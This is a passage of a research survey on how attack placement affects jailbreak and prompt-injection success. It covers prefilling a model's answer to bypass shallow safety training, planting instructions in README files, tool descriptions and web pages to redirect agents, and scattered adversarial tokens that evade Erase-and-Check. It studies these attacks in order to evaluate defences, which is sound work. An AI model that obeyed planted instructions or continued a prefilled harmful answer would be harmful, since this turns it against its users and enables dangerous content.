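Neither of these two papers varied the placement, so their low figures are fixed-position ASRs. The transfer results from Eddoubi and colleagues show that a low ASR at one position may or may not mean a low ASR at another. On Vicuna, the ASR was 24% with the string at the end and at least 49% with it at the front, while on Llama 2, strings from other models failed almost completely in both positions. None of these studies tests placement on a model released in 2026, so it remains unknown how much a current system's ASR depends on it. A first check would take little extra work, because a tester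 who already has the strings only needs to run each request once more with the string at the front.

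## What happens when the attacker can write the start of the model's answer?

Attackers search for adversarial strings that make the model open its answer with agreement, and these searches often fail. An attacker who can write the start of the answer doesn't need the search, because they can write that opening themselves.

A prefill replaces the first k tokens that the model would otherwise have picked. The model's own writing then starts at token k + 1, which it draws from the probabilities

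P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ),

where x is the request and ŷ₁ to ŷₖ are the attacker's tokens. The model's parameters stay the same, but it no longer picks the tokens where a refusal usually begins.

The chance of a harmful answer is the chance of a harmful opening multiplied by the chance that the model continues harmfully after one. Suppose safety training cuts the chance of a harmful opening to 0.1% but leaves the chance of continuing at 60%. An attacker who can only type requests gets a harmful answer 0.06% of the time, while one who can write the opening gets one 60% of the time, because the model no longer has to produce the harmful opening itself.

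### Safety training that acts mainly on the opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that real models are close to this example, and they call the problem shallow safety alignment. On 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2-7B began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time.

Qi and colleagues also tested base models, which have had no safety training. The base version of Llama 2-7B gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but only 2% when they prefilled a short refusal. For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85% to 1%. Training that changes only the opening can therefore make a model look safe. When they compared the next-token probabilities of the base and safety-trained versions across harmful answers, most of the difference was in the first few tokens.

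The trained Llama 2-7B was then prefilled with the first tokens of a harmful answer, and GPT-4 judged whether the attack succeeded. Without a prefill, the attack success rate (ASR) was close to zero.

| Tokens prefilled | ASR, original model | ASR after extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 3% |
| 10 | 52% | 3% |
| 20 | 56% | 3% |
| 40 | 57% | 5% |

Prefilling five tokens had about three-quarters of the effect of prefilling forty. With forty, the model gave harmful answers to 57% of the requests, compared with 69% for the base model without a prefill. The attack therefore undid most of what the safety training had achieved, though the training may have had some effect beyond the opening of the answer.

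According to Qi and colleagues, ordinary training leaves this gap because people who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. Training that rewards or penalises the model's own answers doesn't fill the gap either, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal produces almost no harmful openings to penalise.

The last column of the table shows the results after further training with such examples. The training used 256 harmful requests, half the time with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. The sharp drop in ASR supports this explanation. But all the prefills in the test were within the lengths used in training, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle much longer or more unusual ones.

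*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) links depth to robustness in three other models. Its staged training method suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, and the resulting models also resisted prefills better.

Shallow alignment describes a model's behavior, and a model can continue a harmful answer even when its internal state contains information that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the model's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the model's internal state there. The later in the answer these tokens were inserted, the easier it was to tell harmful answers from harmless ones using that state. The signal was much weaker at ordinary answer tokens.

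### The end of the request or the start of the answer

The same text can have very different effects depending on whether it appears in the user's message or in the model's answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, compared simple, readable text at the start of the answer with attacks that added text to the end of the request. Text at the start of the answer gave much higher attack success rates. It was also more effective than using the request to ask for a particular opening, which suggests that an attacker gains more by writing the opening than by asking for it.

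*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports the same ordering on open-weight and commercial models, including reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Its explanation is similar to that of Qi and colleagues. Safety training contains many harmful user messages followed by refusals, so it also helps against text added to the end of a request, but it rarely teaches a model to check harmful text already in its own answer.

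### Prefills on recent open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues ran the largest test of prefills, covering 50 model configurations from six developers. They used 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, they tried five variants of each of 23 kinds of prefill, for a total of 115 attempts, the same number as in the baseline without prefills.

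Struppek and colleagues report two success rates. The best-attack ASR is the share of requests on which the most successful kind of prefill worked, counting a request if any of that kind's five variants succeeded. The any-attack ASR is the share of requests on which at least one of the 115 attempts succeeded. These resemble the best-single-position and any-position ASRs, except that the position is fixed and only the content varies. For the baseline, they split the 115 plain attempts into 23 groups of five and took the best group.

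| Model | No prefill, best five attempts | No prefill, 115 attempts | Best kind of prefill | Any prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8% | 9% | 92% | 100% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6% | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1% | 1% | 32% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 54% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1-8B Instruct | 67% | 93% | 93% | 98% |

The any-attack ASRs in the last column are nearly all close to 100%, but how much prefilling contributed varies by model. On Kimi-K2-Thinking, repeating the request alone achieved almost nothing, so prefilling caused nearly all of the rise. On Llama 3.1-8B, repeating the request 115 times already reached an ASR of 93%, and prefills mainly reduced the number of attempts the attacker needed.

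Larger models were generally no safer. In one Qwen family, the any-attack ASR rose with size, from 70% at 4 billion parameters to 84% at 235 billion.

Attack success also depended strongly on the kind of prefill. Averaged over six recent models, the most effective kind succeeded on 74% of requests, while one of the simplest succeeded on 20%. A developer who tried only the simple kind could accurately report a low attack success rate for a model that other prefills defeat almost every time.

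### Two channels of the same model

The clearest example of the editable set's effect comes from gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models that OpenAI released for anyone to download. They write their reasoning in one channel and the answer meant for the user in another. Struppek and colleagues used the same 115 prefills per request in different channels. These are the results for the larger model, with 120 billion parameters:

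| Where the prefill goes | Same setting, no prefill | Best kind of prefill | Any prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 0.6% | 17% | 25% |
| Start of the final answer, reasoning left empty | 30% | 91% | 100% |
| Start of the final answer, no reasoning channel | 18% | 78% | 98% |

With the same weights and the same set of prefills, the attacker's success rate rose from 25% to 100% of requests when the attacker could edit the final-answer channel as well as the reasoning channel. On the 20-billion-parameter model, it rose from 26% to 99%. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the 25% rate is about 19% to 32%.

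The attacks on the final answer also removed the model's reasoning, so the rows differ in more than the prefill's position. In the column without prefills, emptying the reasoning channel by itself raised the rate from 0.6% to 30%, with 115 attempts each. On a second set of 313 harmful requests, emptying the channel raised the rate only from 0.3% to 6%, and prefilling the final answer as well raised it to 95%. So most of the rise seems to come from writing the answer's opening, at least once the reasoning is gone.

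Struppek and colleagues don't report a test that lets the model reason normally and then prefills its final answer, so it's unclear how much intact reasoning protects against a prefilled answer. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) makes a related comparison between prefilling the reasoning alone and prefilling both the reasoning and the start of the answer.

The 25% is also a weak guide to how safe the model is when an attacker can edit only its reasoning. All 23 kinds of prefill were generic. Struppek and colleagues also made one specifically for gpt-oss, apparently for the reasoning channel, and it succeeded on 92% of the requests with little refinement. The true worst-case gap between the two editable sets may therefore be closer to 8 points than to 75, and the 25% mostly shows that generic prefills don't work well in the reasoning channel.

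Custom prefills also outperformed generic ones on Qwen3-Next Thinking, succeeding on 55% of requests compared with 32% for the best generic kind. The success rate for custom prefills rose to 84% when the attacker also cut the reasoning short.

### What the judges counted

Struppek and colleagues used two automated judges, and their main figures count an attack as successful only if both judges accepted the same answer. This rule matters most for the 25% figure, which would have been 40% with one judge alone and 84% with the other. Both judges gave 100% for the final answer with the reasoning left empty, so making the final answer editable added 16 to 75 points, depending on which judge is used and whether both must accept.

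The judge that gave the 84% figure also flagged at least one answer for 47% of the requests when the model reasoned normally without a prefill. It probably counts many answers that would give an attacker little help. When Struppek and colleagues checked answers by hand, they found a few harmless ones that the judge had flagged and a few harmful ones it had missed. They didn't verify whether the harmful instructions were correct.

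Several reasoning models, including Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, usually put the harmful content in their reasoning and often then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these responses as successful attacks. That makes sense for a downloaded model, because the attacker can read everything it writes. A service that shows users only the final answer would expose less, so these attack success rates would overstate its risk even if it allowed prefills.

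A successful prefill can also leave the attacker with a less capable model. Without prefills, gpt-oss-120B solved 96% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. When its reasoning channel was empty, most kinds of prefill cut this by 10 to 54 points, and the three that worked best across models cut it by 17 to 38. The harmful requests in the test mostly asked for general information that takes little reasoning to provide, so the 100% may not hold for requests that require working through a difficult technical problem.

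This limit is weaker than it looks, because the prefill made for gpt-oss lowered the model's MATH-500 score by only about 5 points. An attacker who used it would keep most of the model's ability.

### Which hosted services allow prefill

A hosted service decides which positions its customers can edit, and these rules change. According to Invicti's blog post *First tokens*, most providers offered prefill in January 2025. Struppek and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that several providers' interfaces supported it. Anthropic's older documentation recommended prefill for ordinary uses, such as getting answers in a fixed format or keeping a character consistent in role-play. Even then, customers couldn't combine it with the model's extended reasoning mode.

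Anthropic has since withdrawn prefill from its newer models. According to Anthropic's guide for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, a request containing a prefill returns an error, as it did on Claude Fable 5. The restriction began with Claude 4.6 and also applies when Amazon or Google hosts the model, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a notice from the agent software maker Agno.

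OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek may have different rules from Anthropic's in late 2026. Their rules can also vary by model and access method, so a tester has to check the documentation for the exact service.

A service can also lock parts of the model's own text other than prefill. Anthropic's interface rejects requests in which a customer has edited or reordered the model's earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), accounts created since August 31, 2026 also can't reuse a block of reasoning on Claude Fable 5.1 after changing the messages or instructions that came before it. Two customers can therefore have different editable sets on the same model at the same time. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives the purpose as preventing distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output, rather than stopping jailbreaks.

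Blocking prefill stops the attacker from writing the start of the answer but doesn't change the model. An attacker can still try to make the model produce the same opening itself, as searches for adversarial strings do. Qi and colleagues point out that sampling many answers can also produce an opening that isn't a refusal. A hosted model that rejects prefills still needs to be tested against both adversarial strings and repeated sampling.

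For a model that anyone can download, a rule at one hosting company protects only that company's service. A company that hosts gpt-oss-120B and accepts only user messages could cite the 0.6% measured without prefills (one request out of 179), which would fairly describe plain requests to its service with no other jailbreak applied. Someone who runs the same weights at home can write in both channels and switch off any filters the company places around the model, and the corresponding figure for them is 100%.

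## Where in an agent's environment do planted instructions succeed most often?

An outsider who attacks an AI agent can usually only plant instructions where the agent might read them, such as in a web page, a calendar invitation or a file in a software project. They usually can't write the user's message or the start of the model's answer. Some of the places they can reach are far more dangerous than others, but the ranking depends on the agent, the attacker's goal, and whether the tester counts instructions that the agent never read.

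Benchmarks have mostly fixed the injection points in advance. *AgentDojo* (2024), which several later studies build on, has 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how AgentDojo's designers marked injection points where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. An attack success rate (ASR) measured at those points is valid for them, but an attacker may have better places to choose from.

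### The same instruction in 36 places

Guo and colleagues planted the same text in different places. They needed long tasks, because an agent that reads only one file offers only one surface to test. Their coding testbed had ten tasks, each combining two to five programming jobs in one project, with 19 files as possible surfaces. The tool-use testbed had ten tasks, each chaining six to eight AgentDojo tasks, and the 13 surfaces included reviews, shared documents and the memo line of a bank transfer. In ten workflow tasks, the agent worked across GitHub (a code host), Slack (a chat service), Confluence (a wiki) and Jira (an issue tracker).

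Guo and colleagues used 30 tasks, 36 surfaces and 24 attacker goals in total. They planted the instruction at the start, middle or end of one surface at a time. Scripts then checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal.

Their main results are conditional ASRs, which count only the runs in which the agent read the instruction. These are the figures for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, on four of the seven coding goals:

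| Surface | List every file | Add a database security flaw | Copy a system file | Write a biased selection function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| README file | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% |

The other three goals succeeded at most 2% of the time in any kind of file.

Guo and colleagues found that an agent follows the same instruction more often when it appears in some parts of the agent's environment than in others, a pattern they call the trust region effect. They acknowledge that they measured only behaviour, and that "trust" is a label for the pattern rather than something they found inside the model.

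On average, GPT-5.4 followed instructions in README and TODO files 2.6 times as often as in code and data files, but nearly all of that difference comes from the first two goals. On the other five, the average is 2.1% for documentation and 2.6% for code and data. The biased function succeeded most often in code files.

The user's request may also have contributed to the README's advantage. At the start of every coding task, the user told the agent to look around the project and skim any documentation before starting, which in effect recommended the README and TODO files at the top of the project. A test without that opening would show how much of the README's advantage depends on it.

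Guo and colleagues also tried two places that an outsider normally can't edit, the end of the user's request and the description of one of the agent's tools. In either place, instructions for the four goals in the table succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. An instruction to delete a system file, which never worked in any project file, worked there about two-thirds of the time. An attacker who supplies a tool to the agent can write its description, and is therefore much more dangerous than one who can only edit a README.

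In the tool-use testbed, where Guo and colleagues report results mainly for the older GPT-4o, planted instructions succeeded most often in web pages and reviews. Success rates there ranged from 55% to 64% across four groups of goals, compared with 19% to 36% for email. A tester who planted instructions only in emails would have understated how vulnerable GPT-4o was. But the only email tested was a fake Facebook notification, so the low rates may reflect that message more than email in general.

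### The start, middle and end of a surface

Position within a surface mattered much less than the surface itself, at least in coding. These are averages over all surfaces and goals:

| Testbed | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Workflow | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that planted instructions are consistently most effective at the end. The 12-point gain in tool use supports this, but the 0.4-point gap in coding is negligible. They suggest that the end works better because it is closer to the agent's next action, but this doesn't explain why position makes so little difference in coding files. The coding and tool-use results also come from different models, so it's unclear whether the difference comes from the kind of surface or from GPT-4o.

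File length doesn't seem to explain much either. Across 15 files that were already in the coding projects, instructions in longer files succeeded slightly less often, but the correlation was weak and could easily be due to chance.

### Instructions the agent never reads

A planted instruction has to pass two stages. The agent must read it, which is delivery, and then act on it, which is compliance. In symbols,

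P(success) = P(read) × P(success | read),

where the last term is the conditional ASR. A low overall ASR can come from either stage. An agent that never opens the attacker's file hasn't shown that it would resist an instruction there.

Guo and colleagues checked delivery by looking for the exact planted text in what the agent had retrieved. In the tool-use testbed, they also classified the agent's responses to instructions it had read but not successfully carried out. GPT-4o ignored 81% of these instructions, refused 0.7%, and tried but failed to carry out 18%. GPT-5.4 ignored 67% and refused 33%. GPT-4o's conditional ASR in this testbed was 43.6%, so counting these failed attempts, it apparently tried to obey in about 54% of the runs in which it read the instruction.

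Conditional ASR counts only runs in which the agent read the planted text, so it can mislead a reader who wants to know where an attacker should plant it. Gemini-3.1-Pro opened the README and TODO files in under 5% of its coding runs, compared with 77% to 88% for code and data files. Its conditional ASR for documentation was high, but even if it obeyed every instruction it read there, an attacker who used those files would succeed in under 5% of runs. If its average conditional ASR in coding, 67%, held for code and data files, an attacker who used those would succeed in roughly 52% to 59% of runs.

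Guo and colleagues point out that the high figure for documentation is also unstable, because it comes from very few runs. Those runs may also be unusual if Gemini opened the README only when it was looking for guidance, which would make it more likely to follow an instruction. In that case, the conditional ASR wouldn't predict what happens if a user tells the agent to read the README first.

### Different agents have different weak surfaces

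Guo and colleagues ran the same planted text on eight agents. These are the conditional ASRs averaged over surfaces and positions:

| Agent's model | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
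| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 43.6% |

Grok-4.6 and GPT-5-mini shared GPT-5.4's weakness to documentation files. In tool use, however, GPT-4o was most vulnerable to web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini was most vulnerable to cloud-drive documents and calendar entries. Testing Gemini only where GPT-4o was most vulnerable would have missed Gemini's greatest vulnerabilities.

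For GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models, success was so rare that the tests can't show which surfaces are weaker. Placement may still matter for such models, because the low figures are for one fixed wording. Guo and colleagues also trained a program to write injections against GPT-4o and tried them on GPT-5.4 in the tool-use testbed. Those injections succeeded in 33% of 30 test cases, while three standard wordings at the same placements never succeeded. With so few cases, the 95% interval is about 19% to 51%, but even the low end is far above the 0.3% in the table.

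Wording made a similar difference on other tests. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrapped the attacker's request in six standard wordings and planted them in simulated environments. On GPT-5, the attack success rate ranged from 1% to 59% across the wordings. Testing with only the 1% wording would have revealed almost no weak surfaces.

### Choosing a placement in advance

An attacker who can't watch the agent has to guess which surface will work. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of guessing. In the first, they asked GPT-5.4 to rank the placements separately for each test case. In the second, they used a fixed list, ranking kinds of surface by how often they had worked on other cases and always trying the end of a surface first.

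With one attempt in the tool-use testbed, attacks succeeded 53% of the time when their placement came from the fixed list and 42% when GPT-5.4 chose it. GPT-5.4's choices did better in the workflow testbed for some numbers of attempts, and the two methods were about equal in coding. In six of eight comparisons, a trained attacker that used the list did as well as or better than one trained to choose its own placements.

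So an attacker needs the list but doesn't have to analyse each target closely. Guo and colleagues built the list from many test runs against the agent, which an outsider could do only with access to the same agent or a similar one.

Guo and colleagues also let each method try several placements. As the number of placements grows, the success rate approaches the any-position ASR. Both methods had the same number of attempts, so the comparison is fair. But they don't describe a control that retries only the best placement, so retrying may explain some of the gain from extra placements.

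How much the choice of surface adds, compared with better wording, depends on what the attacker already knows. Guo and colleagues measured both on GPT-4o, first with attack goals that had played no part in building the list and then with user tasks that had played no part:

| Wording and surface | New goals | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording, random surface | 25.6% | 38.8% |
| Standard wording, top surface on the list | 34.7% | 77.1% |
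| Trained wording, top surface on the list | 62.7% | 81.8% |

(The 77.1% counts only instructions that GPT-4o read, which may be why it is higher than the 53% for one attempt on the same set of tasks.)

On new goals, the better surface added 9 points and the better wording added 28. On new tasks, the surface added 38 points and the wording added 5. The test sets had only 30 and 24 cases, so each figure could be off by almost 20 points. Still, the reversal makes sense if the best surface depends on the goal, as it did for GPT-5.4 in coding. A list built from results on the same goals already reflects which surfaces suit them, unlike one built from other goals.

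### Does an early instruction work better than a late one?

Three studies from 2026 tested whether it matters when the agent meets the instruction, and their conclusions disagree.

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, found the largest effect. He tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 20 scenarios and planted the instruction in the output of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool. The ASR fell from 60% at the first tool to zero at the fourth. But the agent often finished the task before it reached the later tools. His counts allow a separate estimate for the runs that got far enough to meet the instruction:

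| Tool carrying the instruction | Runs that met it, out of 20 | Successes | Overall ASR | Conditional ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Most of the drop between the first and second tools occurs because the planted instructions reach the agent less often. The conditional ASR also falls, from 67% to 29% by the third tool, but with so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. In one of the two successes at the third tool, the agent had called that tool first. The last two rows provide almost no evidence about longer tasks, because every scenario needed only three tools.

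The tool also changes with depth. In one scenario, the first tool looks up a calendar and the second looks up a contact, so moving the instruction later also puts it in a different tool's output. Rashidi concludes that cleaning only the first tool's output would have stopped 67% of the successful attacks (12 of 18), but the test tried every depth equally often. An attacker who knew about the cleaning would plant the instruction in the second tool's output instead.

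Results for Rashidi's second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, show why it matters to separate delivery from compliance. The model never followed the instruction at any depth. But when the instruction was in the first tool's output, the model called no tool in 9 of 20 runs, so the instruction never reached it in those runs. Only the other 11 runs provide evidence of resistance at that depth, and with no successes in 11, the true conditional ASR could still be as high as about 26%.

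Guo and colleagues separated the effect of reading order from the effect of the surface. They took one workflow task with four surfaces and rewrote the user's request so that the agent read the surfaces in each of the 24 possible orders. Over 1,440 runs of GPT-5.4, the conditional ASR was 6.8% when the agent read the planted surface first, and 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% when it read it second, third and fourth. They conclude that order matters little compared with the surface.

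This is the cleanest of the three designs because each surface appears equally often at each point in the order. But it covers only one task, and attacks succeeded so rarely that even a moderate effect would be hard to detect. The success rate for the surface read first is about one and a half times the average of the other three, which could be chance or a real advantage. The differences between surfaces were not much larger, with success rates ranging from 1.4% for Jira to 6.9% for Slack.

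Those four surfaces also differed in how often the agent read the planted instruction. Judging from the widths of the published confidence intervals, GPT-5.4 read it in only about 150 of the 360 runs that had it in Jira, compared with over 300 for each of the others. Counting all runs, Jira's ASR would be about 0.6% and Slack's about 6.7%. For an attacker choosing between them, that gap is wider than the one in the conditional figures, which count only runs where the model read the instruction.

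Mou and colleagues ran the most varied tests, with 87 tasks in 28 simulated environments and an average of about 16 steps per task. They compared instructions planted at the earliest place the agent would encounter them, the second earliest, and a random one, and found that earlier instructions succeeded more often. As in Rashidi's study, an earlier place is usually also a different tool or field, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing. Mou and colleagues used only places that an agent had reached in runs without an attack. The agent is therefore likely to encounter the instruction, but it may take a different route the next time and miss it.

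The success rates aren't directly comparable either. Mou and colleagues score an attack by the share of automated checks it passes, so an incomplete attack can receive partial credit. Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the attacker achieved the goal.

The three results are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them. When an agent may stop before it reaches the later surfaces, it is clearly more likely to read an early instruction than a late one. Once the agent has read the instruction, the advantage of early placement is uncertain and may be small. Researchers could settle this by running the tasks from Mou and colleagues with the shuffled reading order from Guo and colleagues, then reporting both the overall ASR and the ASR among runs where the agent read the instruction.

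Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's conditional ASR in coding also varied with task length, from 23.8% on tasks with a single job to 10.7% on tasks with four or five. An evaluation that uses only short tasks can therefore produce a higher ASR than one that uses long tasks, even when the agent reads the planted instructions in both.

The studies agree more closely about position within a single tool response. Mou and colleagues found that when an attacker could write in several fields of a response, instructions in later fields succeeded more often. This matches the tool-use testbed, where instructions worked better at the end. They also found that instructions succeeded more often in free-form text than in structured formats such as JSON, which label each piece of data. Changing only a tool's output format may therefore make a field less dangerous.

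### Four places on a networking site

For web agents, the places where planted instructions succeed most often can depend closely on the user's request. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted text on copies of six popular sites for *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link. On a copy of LinkedIn, they compared four places to plant the text. The user asked the agent to find out where a job candidate could legally work, and told it either to look in the "About" section or only to check the profile.

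| Where the text was | User named the "About" section | User named only the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Random post in the feed | 1% | 4% |
| Candidate's post in the feed | 7% | 9% |
| Recommendations on the profile | 20% | 29% |
| "About" section of the profile | 59% | 52% |

These figures combine three open-weight models. They are overall ASRs, so a low rate in the feed could mean that the agent didn't read the post or that it read it and ignored it. The agent had to pass through the feed to reach the profile, so it probably saw at least the candidate's post. If so, it mostly ignored text unrelated to its task.

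The user expected to find the answer in the "About" section, so text there could pass for a step in the task. The result is therefore a poor guide to other requests. If the user had asked for a summary of the latest posts, the feed might well have been the most dangerous place.

The exact numbers are also doubtful. Korgul and colleagues give separate results for the three models, with success rates in the "About" section of 16% to 30%, which cannot average to 52% or 59%. With DeepSeek-R1, planted instructions succeeded more often in the recommendations than in the "About" section (28% compared with 20%) when the user named only the profile. The contrast between the profile and the feed holds in both sets of results, but the order of the two profile sections doesn't.

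The benchmark's main attack success rates, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1, come from testing one fixed location per site. The LinkedIn test suggests that choosing other locations could have changed these rates a great deal.

### In the source document or in the prompt

When software puts a whole document into the prompt, the model always receives the planted text, so the attack's success depends only on whether the model follows it. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested this in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* with five models that turned supplier documents into industrial records, such as hazard summaries, inspection reports and customs forms. In half of 3,000 trials, they hid the instruction at a random place in the source document, and in the other half they added it to the end of the prompt.

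Planted instructions had an attack success rate (ASR) of 57.0% when placed in the document and 73.2% when placed at the end of the prompt. The end of the prompt had the higher ASR for all five types of instruction, including those that told the model to omit information or enter false data. But ASR varied far more by model than by position, with averages from 11% for a Claude Sonnet model to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B.

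Watson and colleagues suggest that the end of the prompt works better because it is closest to where the model starts writing. Their test can't confirm this, because it changes both the instruction's position and whether it is inside the source document. Text outside the document may look more like a genuine request from the user, regardless of its position. The test also compares an average over random positions with a single fixed position. Placing the instruction at the end of the source document would help separate these explanations.

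The two figures also apply to different attackers. A dishonest supplier can edit the document but not the rest of the prompt, so the 73.2% applies only to someone who can alter the request on its way to the model. The supplier's 57.0% is an attack success rate averaged across positions in the document, so a supplier who knew which position worked best could do better.

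## Does a defence that works at one position work at others?

Developers often build or test a defence against attacks at one position, such as text added to the end of a prompt. Whether it also works at other positions depends on the type of defence. Some defences come with a proof that specifies which positions it covers. Others are trained on examples of attacks and may learn where the attacks were as well as what they looked like.

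### A proof for added text

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces Erase-and-Check, a defence against text that an attacker adds to a harmful request. Erase-and-Check runs a safety filter, a program that labels a prompt harmful or safe, on the whole prompt and on versions with some tokens removed. If the filter labels any version harmful, the defence treats the prompt as harmful.

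Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request, and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens after it. Erase-and-Check removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to the last 20. One of these removals leaves exactly the original request, which the filter flags. This works whatever the added tokens are and however the attacker found them. So if the filter catches 95% of plain harmful requests, Erase-and-Check catches at least 95% of the same requests with any 20 tokens added at the end.

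This is certified robustness, a proof that no attack up to a stated size, limited to a stated set of editable positions, can change the output. The proof works only if one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the defender has to remove tokens wherever the attacker could have added them. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat three cases separately: text added at the end, text added in one block anywhere, and tokens scattered through the prompt.

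The number of shortened versions can be counted directly. For a prompt of n tokens and an attacker who adds at most d, there are d versions for text at the end and nd − d(d − 1)/2 for one block anywhere. For scattered tokens, the number is C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d). These are the counts for a 34-token prompt, such as a 14-token request with 20 tokens added:

| Where the attacker may add text | Versions to check, up to 2 tokens | Versions to check, up to 20 tokens |
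|---|---|---|
| At the end | 2 | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | 67 | 490 |
| Scattered anywhere | 595 | about 15.2 billion |

At a thousand checks a second, the last case would take nearly six months for a single prompt. A proof for scattered tokens also covers a single block and text at the end, since both are special cases, but a proof for text at the end covers only that case.

Kumar and colleagues name running time as the main limitation. They also report that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the defence removes more tokens, because the filter has to check more versions of each prompt and could wrongly flag any of them. If a filter wrongly flagged one safe version in a thousand, and its errors were independent, 20 checks would reject about 2% of safe prompts and 490 checks about 39%. Real errors are probably correlated, which would lower these figures. But removing words can also change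 what a prompt asks. For example, "How do I not burn down my house?" becomes alarming if the defence removes "not".

The guarantee covers only added text. If an attacker rewords the request, removing text cannot restore the original, so the defence depends on whether the filter recognises the new wording.

### A proof for one patch in an image

A similar argument can protect an image classifier against a single patch of known size, wherever it is. The defender prepares a set of masks, blank squares placed so that at least one completely covers the patch in any location. The classifier labels the image with every pair of masks applied. The defender looks for a mask that gives the same label whichever second mask is added, and uses that label.

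Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. On the attacked image, one of the masks hides the patch, so every pair that includes it produces the correct label, and that mask passes the test. Any other mask that passes must also have the correct label, because one of its pairs includes the mask that hides the patch. The answer is therefore correct whatever the patch contains. PatchCleanser (2022) is a well-known defence that masks images twice in this way.

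Here too, covering more locations has drawbacks for the defender. Using a separate mask for each of the 6,561 places where a 20 by 20 patch fits on a 100 by 100 image would produce about 21.5 million pairs of masks. Sixteen masks of 40 by 40 pixels also cover every location and make only 120 pairs. But two of these larger masks can hide up to 32% of the image, so the classifier will label fewer clean images correctly under every pair, and the proof will apply to fewer images.

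The proof holds for every location, but only for a single patch no larger than the stated size. No single mask can hide two patches that are far apart, or the 50 scattered pixels that were more effective than a 400-pixel square in tests by Croce and colleagues.

Earlier certified defences were much weaker. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, judged one method's certified robustness too low for many practical uses, even against patches of 2 by 2 or 5 by 5 pixels.

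### Scattered strings against nine defences

Jeong and colleagues, whose scan never found the end of a request to be the best gap, also tested their attack against defences. They compared an ordinary GCG string at the end of the prompt with the same number of tokens spread over gaps that their method chose. These are the attack success rates (ASRs) on 50 requests, after a manual check:

| Defence | String at the end | Tokens spread out |
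|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-Check, version for text at the end | 0% | 52% |
| Erase-and-Check, sampled version for scattered text | 24% | 70% |
| SmoothLLM, swap version | 44% | 86% |
| SmoothLLM, insert version | 22% | 76% |
| SmoothLLM, patch version | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 0% |
| RPO | 32% | 30% |
| SafeDecoding | 8% | 10% |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 16% | 16% |

The 52% in the first row is consistent with the certificate, which covers only tokens added at the end of the prompt. That version of Erase-and-Check removed up to 20 tokens from the end, and its proof requires one of the shortened prompts to be the original request. When the added tokens are between the words of the request, removing tokens from the end leaves many of them in place and deletes part of the request, so none of the shortened prompts is the original.

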